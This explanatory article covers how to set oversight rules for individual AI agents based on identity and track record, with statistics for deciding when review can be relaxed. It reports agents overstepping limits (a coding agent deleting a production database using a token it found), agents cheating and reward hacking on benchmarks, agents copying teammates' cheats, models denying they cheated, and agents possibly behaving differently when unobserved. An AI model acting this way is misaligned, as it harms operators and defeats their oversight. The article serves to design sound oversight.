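# Setting oversight rules for individual AI agents by identity and deployment maturity

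## What it means to set oversight rules for an individual agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can act in other systems, for example by sending an email, changing a database record or paying out money. Organisations that run agents write oversight rules, which determine whether an action goes ahead, is blocked, waits for a person's approval or is reviewed afterwards. Many of these rules depend only on the action, so a small payment goes through and a large one waits for approval. A rule can also depend on the agent, giving one with a long clean record more freedom than one deployed yesterday.

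Suppose an online retailer has two refund agents. Both read customers' complaints, look up the orders and pay refunds. The company deployed the new agent yesterday. The established agent has completed 200 sessions, and its logs show very few refunds that needed correcting. Each agent has its own name in the company's systems, but their credentials give them the same role and access. This contrast follows Sato's *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Should the same oversight rules apply to both agents?

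The retailer could reasonably answer either way. Whoever checks refunds has limited attention, and it seems better to focus it on the agent that nobody has yet seen at work. But the 200 sessions cover only refunds already paid, and the next complaint may contain something none of them did, such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text to mislead the agent).

### From complaint to payment

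*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person. The paper lists four components: a model that reasons, a harness that supplies instructions and guardrails, tools that connect the model to other software, and an environment that determines which files and systems the agent can reach.

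The model produces only text. To pay a refund, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs. In the sample code in AWS's *Policy integration*, a call to a refund tool contains an order number (12346), an amount (750) and a reason ("Defective product"). Ordinary software around the model reads the message and passes it to the payment system. The result returns to the model as more text, and the loop continues.

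A company can put a check between the model's request for a refund and the refund itself. The component that does the checking is the enforcement point. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a policy decision point, which evaluates the rules to reach a decision, from a policy enforcement point, which carries it out. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call by default, and the company writes policies that allow particular calls under particular conditions.

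Telling an agent the rules is not enough, because an instruction influences what a model attempts but does not stop the attempt from succeeding. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, in which the surrounding program, not the model, enforces permissions. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, along with every volume-level backup. The agent's instructions forbade anything destructive without approval, but when it ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, it found a token with enough authority and deleted the data with one command.

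Auth0, which sells identity software, concludes from the case that agents need better identity software. The case also suggests a limit of enforcement points. AWS's gateway checks only the tool traffic that passes through it, so an agent that finds a stray token may be able to call a system directly, without the gateway evaluating its policy.

### Allow, block, ask first, review afterwards

Under an oversight rule, the enforcement point can do one of four things with a call: allow it, block it, hold it until a person approves it, or let it through and mark it for later review. Anthropic offers users the first three as settings for individual actions, so a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries,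 includes the fourth among its human control points and pairs auditing after the task with reversibility. Later review works well for a mislabelled complaint because a clerk can relabel it. A refund is harder to recover from a customer, so reviewing it afterwards mostly helps to prevent the next mistake.

Requiring an agent to ask before it acts is a good safeguard for a handful of actions, but it quickly becomes less effective as the requests add up. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which criminals flood a user with sign-in prompts until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains people in the same habit. AWS and Anthropic report the same problem; one calls it approval fatigue, and the other describes users tuning prompts out. A clerk who approves several hundred refunds a day is probably not reading them.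 The practical reason to treat the two refund agents differently is that requiring fewer approvals for the established agent lets the clerk review the new agent's requests properly.

### Identity, permission and autonomy

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. When a refund call arrives, the system must verify the key or token sent with it to identify the caller, such as the established agent, before it can apply that agent's rules.

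If the two refund agents shared a key, the system could confirm that a refund agent was calling but not which one, so any rule about an individual agent would fail. NIST therefore wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the person or system that operates them. Authentication alone is not enough for the retailer, however. Auth0 points out that an agent that summarises support tickets and also issues refunds may present the same broad credential for both jobs, in which case the identity system cannot distinguish between them.

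Authorisation hides a further distinction, between permission and autonomy. Permission is what an agent can technically do. Autonomy is how much of it the agent does without a person. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* illustrates the point with an agent that books meetings. In one version it finds a free slot, proposes it and sends the invitation once the user agrees. In another it finds the slot and books it. Both versions can change the calendar, and only the second does so unsupervised. (AWS says "agency" where this account says "permission".)

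How much an agent can do and how much it does without human involvement can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs in the background all day without supervision. The paper contrasts it with an agent that has many tools but deliberately stops to ask for feedback. AWS agrees that an agent can be high on one scale and low on the other, yet the four categories in its matrix raise both together, from none to full. A company that treated those categories as successive stages could easily give an agent more access when it only meant to require fewer approvals.

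The retailer can keep the refund agents' permissions identical, with the same tools and the same maximum refund, but require the new agent to submit every refund to a clerk while the established agent pays small ones itself.

### What a rule can depend on

An access rule is a set of tests, or policy conditions, and the tests can concern the agent, the action or the circumstances. The retailer might adopt one rule of each sort:

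- **Agent:** an agent with fewer than 50 completed sessions needs a person's approval for every refund. (The figure is only an illustration.)
- **Action:** agents may pay refunds below $500.
- **Circumstances:** no agent may pay a refund on an order more than 90 days old.

The second and third come from AWS's examples in Cedar, the open-source language in which companies write policies for its gateway. The 90-day rule counts as a rule about circumstances because the same refund on the same order passes on day 89 and fails on day 91. Circumstances also include the agent's recent activity. With the session rules in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a company can block an action after a set number of uses or keep a running total under a budget.

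Cedar combines rules in a fixed way. A call goes through only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it, and the order of the rules makes no difference. Asking first takes slightly more work, since Cedar's rules either permit or forbid. One method is a session rule that forbids the refund unless the log already contains a person's approval. For the two agents, the three rules together give these results:

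| Refund request | New agent | Established agent |
|---|---|---|
| $300, order 20 days old | Ask first | Allow |
| $750, order 20 days old | Block | Block |
| $300, order 120 days old | Block | Block |

The agent's record changes the answer only in the first row. The $500 limit is a permission ceiling, the most an agent may ever do, regardless of how many good sessions it has had. This seems right because misjudging the established agent could then cost the retailer a run of small refunds, but not a large one.

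A rule based on an agent's role applies to every agent with that role. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* contains a sample policy that lets callers with the role "refund-agent" pay refunds below 200. Both of the retailer's agents have that role, so the policy applies equally to both. To distinguish between them, the company has to attach something else to each identity, such as a status or a session count, and keep it up to date.

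The source of each fact also matters. AWS notes that the model cannot invent or alter a customer's tier when it arrives inside a signed token, whereas the inputs of a tool call come from the model. The session count in the first rule therefore has to come from the company's records, never from the agent. The 90-day rule is vulnerable because, in AWS's example, the order date is one of the tool's inputs. A model that supplied the wrong date could get an old order past the rule unless the refund system checked the date against its own records.

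### Least privilege, zero trust and earned trust

Two older principles of computer security are relevant here. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Zero trust, as *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines it, adds that nobody is trusted implicitly, whether for being inside the company network or for having logged in earlier. The paper illustrates implicit trust with an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the terminal is then trusted. Zero trust instead checks each request, as close as possible to the resource being protected.

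Least privilege, the first principle, is harder to apply to agents. A payroll program does the same things every month, so the permissions it needs are easy to list. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. OWASP, a community that publishes lists of common software risks, has added a companion principle of "least agency", which limits autonomy rather than permissions. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* defines it as granting only the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks.

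The zero trust slogan, "never trust, always verify", is hard to reconcile with letting an agent earn trust. If the established agent may skip approval because of what it did last month, the company has apparently gone back to checking once and trusting from then on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe how this goes wrong in a hypothetical case close to the retailer's. A support agent gets broad access at start-up, and the system keeps reusing that first "allow" decision. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses the old decision to reach account functions, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

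Yet the same agencies recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent's independence grows in steps, alongside a policy decision for each action. The two are compatible if the agent's track record informs each decision but never replaces it. Rose and colleagues allow for this by listing previously observed behaviour among the things a policy may consider, and they prefer systems that take a requester's recent history into account. In their example, the system raises an alert when a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100.

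That example is only a partial precedent for earned trust, because it uses history to make the system stricter. Using history to relax a check is a bolder step. Rose and colleagues do describe systems that grant access when a confidence score passes a threshold, and a good history could presumably raise the score. For the refund agents, a sensible compromise would let an agent with 200 clean sessions issue a $300 refund without waiting for a clerk, while the enforcement point still checks the caller's identity, the amount and the order date in session 201. Those checks cannot establish whether 200 clean sessions are good evidence about the next one.

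### Maturity of the agent, the model and the organisation

Deployment maturity is how far an agent has progressed from first deployment to tested production use, as its operator judges it. It is separate from the capability of the underlying model. If the retailer built the new agent on a much stronger model than the established one, the new agent might well read complaints better from the first hour. It would still be immature, because nobody has watched it work with this company's tools, orders and customers. A model's test scores are evidence about only one of the four components Anthropic identifies in an agent, and Anthropic notes that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

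Capability does not dictate autonomy either. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weaker one works alone on simple, well-defined tasks. The retailer can therefore give its most capable agent the least autonomy.

An organisation's "AI maturity" is different from an agent's deployment maturity. It describes how ready the company's staff, data, security and management are to run AI. Both refund agents belong to the same retailer, so its AI maturity cannot justify treating them differently. It does, however, limit which rules the retailer can enforce. A company whose logs do not tie each action to a particular agent has no track records to consult, however long its agents have been running.

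Official advice can blur the difference between an agent's own track record and the maturity of the organisation's controls. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". The assurance measures belong to the organisation, so a retailer could improve them considerably, with better logging and faster alerts, before a new agent had issued its first refund.

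## Deciding when a clean record justifies less review

The retailer wants to know whether 200 clean sessions are enough to let its established refund agent pay a $300 refund without waiting for a clerk. The case for allowing this assumes that agents differ in how often they go wrong and that a track record reveals the difference. It also assumes that review takes money and attention, so a company should use it where it prevents the most harm. If all this holds, the retailer can work out roughly how long a record has to be, which depends mostly on how much a single mistake would cost.

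### How much agents differ

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) counts an agent as cheating if it interferes with whatever scores its work, meets a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

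Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so more runs could easily reorder the models with the lowest rates, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between Astra and Flash.

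These figures describe models in Gray Swan's scenarios, and the retailer's two agents might well run on the same model. Any difference between them would then come from their instructions, tools and customers, which no public benchmark covers. A model can also be more reliable in some respects than in others. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading models but were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to prompt injection. The retailer can use a published score as a first guess about a new agent, but it needs its own logs for anything more precise.

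A very bad agent shows up in the logs almost at once. An agent that goes wrong in 62.8% of runs has less than a 1% chance of completing five runs without an error. Smaller differences take much longer to appear. After 50 runs, an agent with a 4.1% error rate has about a one in eight chance of a clean log, while an agent with a 0.8% rate has about a two in three chance. If both logs are clean, the retailer cannot use them to tell the agents apart. By 200 runs, the agent with the 4.1% rate will almost certainly have made at least one error.

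### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a clerk takes four minutes to check a refund and costs the retailer $30 an hour. Each review then costs $2. To decide whether it is worth $2, the retailer needs three more quantities:

- **p**, the error rate, is the chance that a given action is wrong.
- **L** is the average loss when a wrong action goes through.
- **r**, the catch rate, is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer notices and stops.

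Without review, each action loses the retailer p × L on average. A reviewer who catches a share r of the errors saves r × p × L. With c for the cost of a review, reviewing pays when

r × p × L > c

and dividing both sides by r × L gives the error rate below which the retailer can stop:

p < c / (r × L)

Suppose a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If a typical refund error loses $50, reviewing refunds saves money only when the agent gets more than 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%, of them wrong. If the agent instead changes suppliers' bank details, and an error sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the threshold falls to 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 changes.

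The same arithmetic determines which refunds a clerk with limited time should check. Say the new agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and the established agent 0.5%. Checking a $300 refund from the new agent saves $12 on average, six times the $2 the check costs. Checking one from the established agent saves $1.20, so the retailer loses 80 cents on each check.

Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing $50,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $500. That is a reasonable way for a large retailer to assess refunds. A company that one error could bankrupt, or whose agent could injure somebody, should give large losses more weight than the formula does.

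### From a threshold to a number of runs

Nobody knows an agent's true error rate, so the retailer has to infer it from the log. If each run goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all go right is (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the same model, giving the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p)^n.

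If the error rate were high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent makes no errors in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). An agent therefore needs about 60 clean runs to meet the 5% threshold for $50 errors, and about 60,000 to meet the 0.005% threshold for $50,000 errors.

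Setting 3/n equal to the threshold gives n = 3rL/c, where n is the number of clean runs, r is the share of errors that review catches, L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, the agent needs 1.2 clean runs for every dollar an error could cost.

| Loss per error | Review can stop below | Clean runs needed | Cost of reviewing them |
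|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% | 60 | $120 |
| $300 | 0.83% | 360 | $720 |
| $500 | 0.5% | 600 | $1,200 |
| $50,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 | $120,000 |

By this standard, 200 clean sessions support unreviewed refunds of up to about $167, assuming each session contained one refund and a wrong refund loses the whole amount. Letting the established agent pay $300 refunds without review would be premature unless the retailer can usually recover half of a mistaken payment.

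One error in 200 runs raises the upper bound from 1.5% to about 2.4% and lowers the largest refund that the record supports to roughly $105. The agent would then need about 570 runs instead of 360 to qualify for $300 refunds.

The 95% bound is cautious, and a retailer that only wants to be right on average could use a lower figure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). They apply this to software development methods, but the arithmetic is the same for refunds. After 60 clean runs the expected error rate is 1/62, or 1.6%, about a third of the upper bound. On that basis, review could stop after 18 clean runs where an error costs $50, and after about 20,000 where it costs $50,000.

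Caution matters more when a company monitors many agents at once. If 20 agents each have a true error rate of 5%, about one will produce 60 clean runs by luck, and the company would pick out that agent as trustworthy.

### Cheap errors first, costly errors much later

The number of clean runs needed rises in proportion to the loss an error would cause, so a record can justify less review of low-loss tasks long before high-loss ones. An agent that handles 100 small refunds a day completes the 60 runs it needs on its first day. At the same pace, the 60,000 runs needed for changes to suppliers' bank details would take 600 days, and they would usually take longer because few companies make 100 such changes a day.

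Engineers of safety-critical software met this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for a period t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it survives a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has only an even chance of lasting as long again. Even odds of another billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of observation without a failure.

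Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until the first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

Refund agents do not have to be as reliable as flight controls, and 60,000 runs are expensive but feasible. The more useful lesson is that confidence after a short test comes mostly from what the assessor believed before it. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Similarly, a company that lets an agent change bank details after 60 clean runs is relying on its prior opinion of the model or the vendor, because the runs have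 added very little evidence.

Simulation is one way around the shortage of runs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a simple test environment that ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core of ordinary hardware. At that rate, one core would finish 60,000 cases in just over three minutes. An agent is far slower, but if it needs a minute for each complaint, 250 copies could handle 60,000 invented complaints in four hours.

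In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. Their doubts were now about the test harness and the oracle, which judges whether each answer is right. The retailer would have the same difficulty, since somebody has to know the correct outcome of 60,000 invented complaints. The complaints also have to resemble real ones because, as the 1993 paper stresses, a reliability estimate applies only to a program in a particular environment.

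Another approach is to require less confidence at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft, which might make 1,000 test flights before certification and then 100 million or more in service. The tests can support a prediction for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, but not for the whole service life. If those six months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six.

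The retailer could let the established agent make another 200 small refunds without review, check the results, and then decide about the next 400. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an even chance of at least one mistake among those 200. The retailer could tolerate that risk if a mistake cost $50, but taking it would be reckless if a mistake cost $50,000.

The method only works if the retailer finds out whether the refunds were correct. Review is the main way errors get into the log, so once it stops, a month of undetected errors looks the same as a month without errors. Checking a random one in 20 refunds would still provide some evidence, at a cost of ten cents per refund.

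### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but refunds rarely are. If 60 complaints concern the same faulty kettle, an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle them all correctly, so the 60 successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to 60. In an extreme case, where 60 runs fall into six kinds and all the runs of a kind succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the failure rate is the one for six runs, 39% instead of 5%.

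*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that workplace agents create while they run, derives many of its test cases from the same 76 source tasks. Because cases from the same task tend to have similar results, it calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks, along with all their cases. A retailer could similarly count how many kinds of complaint an agent has handled, as well as how many complaints.

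Even a suspicion that runs are linked can change how much confidence a clean record justifies. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found scenarios in which flawless operation gave an assessor less confidence than operation with some failures. If the assessor began with too little confidence in the system, further clean testing eventually lowered that confidence.

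One intuitive explanation for this is that if each outcome tends to repeat the one before, a long clean streak may only mean that the system has not yet had a run of failures. A few isolated failures, each followed by a recovery, are evidence that failures do not cluster. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming independence did no harm, so the rule of three remains usable. Before relying on it, the retailer should ask what could make an agent's errors cluster. An agent with a memory might carry a wrong conclusion from one complaint to the next, or many customers might try the same new fraud in the same week.

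Other agents can also link an agent's runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents worked on problems with automated checks they could fool, and they could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. On a new problem with no submissions to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

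Those rates would not apply directly to refunds, where there is no visible test to game, but they are a reason to treat a record earned alone as weak evidence of how the same agent will behave in a team. If the retailer's agents consult a shared log of past refunds, they could all copy one agent's bad shortcut.

### Severe errors that a short record misses

So far, every error within a given kind of action has carried the same loss. Real errors vary greatly in how much harm they do, and the worst are usually rare. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of agent misbehavior that users reported in public posts. A language model classified about 41% as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical.

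Suppose an agent makes one error in 100 runs, and 3.4% of its errors cost $50,000 while the rest cost $50. On average, the company loses about 50 cents per run to the ordinary errors and $17 to the severe ones. A $2 review of each run that catches 80% of errors would save nearly $14 per run on severe errors, which easily justifies the review. The savings on ordinary errors would be only about 40 cents per run, too little to justify it alone.

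But a severe error occurs only about once in 2,900 runs, so 200 reviewed runs have a 93% chance of containing none. A manager who estimated the loss per error from runs without a severe error would put it at $50 and stop the reviews.

The 3.4% figure is doubtful, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a misspelt label. If the true share were a tenth of that, review would save about $1.76 per run in total and would no longer pay. The decision therefore depends on a number that cannot be estimated from a short record, and even a long record may not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of execution.

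The retailer's $500 ceiling on refunds avoids much of this problem because it also limits the cost of errors the agent has not yet made. The record then only has to show that errors are rare enough to make a $500 loss on each one acceptable, which takes about 600 clean runs. A budget for total refunds would limit the loss from repeats of the same mistake.

Logging the kind of error also helps. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record that a safety monitor failed but not how. In such logs, braking for no reason and failing to brake each count as one failure. They found that these data can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A refund agent can likewise fail in two ways, by refusing a valid claim or by paying a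 fraudulent one. If the log marks both as "corrected", a reviewer can't tell which error the agent is making.

It is less clear whether good behaviour on small refunds counts towards large ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, links low-stakes cheating to trouble where the stakes are higher. If that is right, a bad record on small refunds is a good reason to keep an agent away from large ones. A clean record is weaker evidence that the agent can be trusted with large refunds, because fraudsters put less effort into small ones and the agent may never have met a determined fraudster.

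### Errors that reviewers miss

A clerk who approves everything will produce a clean log for any agent. When reviewers catch only a share r of the errors, a clean log limits the rate of caught errors, r × p, so the upper bound on the error rate p becomes 3/(rn). At a catch rate of 0.8, the retailer needs 75 clean approvals instead of 60 for the $50 case, and 75,000 for the $50,000 case. At a catch rate of 0.1, an agent could get nearly half its refunds wrong and still have 60 clean approvals.

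Careless review also distorts the decision to stop reviewing. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its $500 refunds wrong, and the clerks notice one error in ten. Reviewing saves $1 per refund and costs $2, so by the formula the retailer should stop. This review is indeed not worth its cost, but the agent is losing an average of $10 per refund, and clerks who caught 80% of the errors would save $8 of that.

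A review can therefore fail to justify its cost either because the agent is good or because the reviewers are bad at catching mistakes. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, so a company that relied on it alone might give the most freedom to the agents it supervises least effectively.

The retailer therefore needs to measure the catch rate, which is difficult. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that people who look for cheating usually rely on human inspection or on language models as judges, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. The retailer could similarly add refund requests it knows are wrong to the clerk's queue. If the clerk stops 40 out of 50, the catch rate is about 0.8.

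Even careful investigators cannot be sure they have found everything. When NIST searched old test transcripts for cheating, people confirmed every case it reported, but NIST warned that its search tool could have missed others. Asking the agent is unlikely to reveal the missed cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

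Review can also remove the evidence needed to judge the agent. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, this does not show that braking was necessary. Likewise, when a clerk blocks a refund, the retailer may never learn whether the customer had a valid claim. Some errors surface only weeks later, such as when an auditor finds fraud, so the retailer should correct the log before counting clean runs.

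An agent may behave differently when nobody is checking its work, so a record earned entirely under review is weaker evidence of what it will do without review.

### How people extend trust in practice

Few people who supervise agents calculate any of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions choose full auto-approval, in which the coding agent runs without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%.

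More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic's interpretation of the two trends is that people change how they supervise agents as evidence builds their trust. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

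Some of Anthropic's other findings support this. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less attention alone should not have improved results, though better models could explain both changes. A short record also seems to be enough for most actions, since only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls sampled from Anthropic's wider customer base appeared irreversible.

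There are also good reasons to suspect habit. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users who always wanted to give the agent more independence but only later changed the setting. The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably have stopped using it long before reaching that total.

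Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching errors, so a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% does not mean an equal rise in errors caught. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In its breakdown of reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

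Across Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. This seems to conflict with the review formula, which would usually call for more review of complex tasks because they presumably go wrong more often and their mistakes may do more harm. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may do much of the complex work, but neither explanation shows that the lighter supervision is safe.

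If trust were calibrated, auto-approval would follow the agent's record. It would rise quickly for actions that are easy to undo, rise slowly for those that are hard to undo, and fall after a serious mistake. Anthropic's curves follow the user's experience instead, and they do not show how often auto-approved actions turned out to be wrong. They could reflect users who have learned when the agent is reliable or users who have grown tired of clicking "approve", and the data probably include both.

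Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. This is reasonable for software, where a developer can run the code, compare versions and reject the result before releasing it. Anthropic cautions that the shift away from approving each action may be slower, or take a different form, where checking an agent's output requires as much expertise as producing it. Refunds are also harder to stop in time. A coding session can last long enough for someone to notice a problem and intervene, but a refund takes a single tool call, and the money has gone by the time a clerk sees it.

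## Establishing which agent is asking

These calculations all require the retailer to know which agent paid each refund. The log can record this only if every request includes an identity, and the retailer first has to decide what that identity refers to.

### What an identity can name

In the January returns rush, the retailer runs its established refund agent as 500 instances, identical copies that each work on a different complaint. Over a week they pay 10,000 refunds. The retailer could count this as one agent with 10,000 runs or as 500 agents with about 20 runs each.

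Existing standards do not settle which is right. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes an Internet Engineering Task Force session on OAuth, a widely used standard that gives software limited access through tokens. Flanagan concedes that people in the field have not always been precise about whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it. Booth and colleagues also asked the public whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

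An identity could name at least five things, and a track record means something different for each:

| The identity names | In the retailer's case | What the track record describes |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The language model, which also drafts marketing emails | Everything the model does, in any job |
| A template | A design from which the company builds refund agents for clothing and for electronics | How the design performs with different tools and limits |
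| A configured agent | The clothing refund agent, under one name through every edit | 10,000 refunds, some of them paid under old instructions |
| A version | That agent with its model, prompt and tools all fixed | Only refunds paid by the set-up now running |
| A running instance | One of the 500 copies | About 20 refunds |

Suppose all 10,000 refunds were correct and came from one version. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.03% for the version, but about 14% for any single instance. If an agent needs 1.2 clean runs for each dollar at risk, the version's combined record would support unreviewed refunds of more than $8,000, while one instance's record would support $17.

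Pooling the runs seems right when the instances share a model, prompt and tools, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes. But it can hide a single faulty instance. Say one of the 500 reads a misleading document, keeps it in memory and gets all 20 of its refunds wrong. If the other 499 make no mistakes, the pooled error rate is only 0.2%, well below the 0.5% needed for reviewing $500 refunds to pay for itself. Sorting the log by instance would reveal that every error came from one copy. The retailer should therefore pool results by version but also log the instance, so that it can shut down one copy and leave the rest running.

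The broader units are mostly useful for a first guess. Gray Swan's cheating rates are records of models, and a template's record would help if the retailer built a third refund agent from the same design. The configured agent is the most convenient unit to count by, because its name stays the same when somebody edits the prompt. That is also the trouble with it. After an edit on a Thursday, most of the week's refunds describe a set-up that no longer runs. (How much of the record should survive such a change is a separate decision.)

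### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent also needs authority to act, which it can hold in three ways. Microsoft Entra, a widely used identity service, supports all three.

The agent can act under its own identity. The log records the refund agent as the actor, and the agent has the permissions the company gave it, whoever prompted the action. This suits work done when nobody is present, such as handling a complaint that arrives at 3 a.m. The danger is that anyone who can talk to the agent can use its permissions. A temporary worker who is not allowed to pay refunds could ask the agent to pay one, and the payment system would check only the agent's permissions.

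With on-behalf-of access, the agent uses the identity and permissions of the signed-in person it works for. When a clerk asks it to settle a complaint, the request carries a token showing that the clerk delegated the job. The temporary worker can't get a refund issued this way, because the worker has no refund permission to pass on. The log should name both the clerk and the agent, but a system that records only the person in the token will list the agent's refund as the clerk's own action.

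*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version at a major cloud provider. Each request carries the person's token, the agent's own identity and context, such as the incident that triggered the work. The agent gets only the access that all three allow. For example, if a clerk may change addresses and pay refunds of up to $2,000, but the agent may only pay refunds of up to $500, then an agent working for that clerk may pay refunds of up to $500 and may not change addresses.

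Over eight months, with more than 20 agents and 123 human users, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. Much of this may be due to a blunter rule that denied agents any changes to core platforms and network devices. The design is also awkward for incidents that happen after hours, such as the retailer's 3 a.m. complaint, which would have to wait because the person must have an active session.

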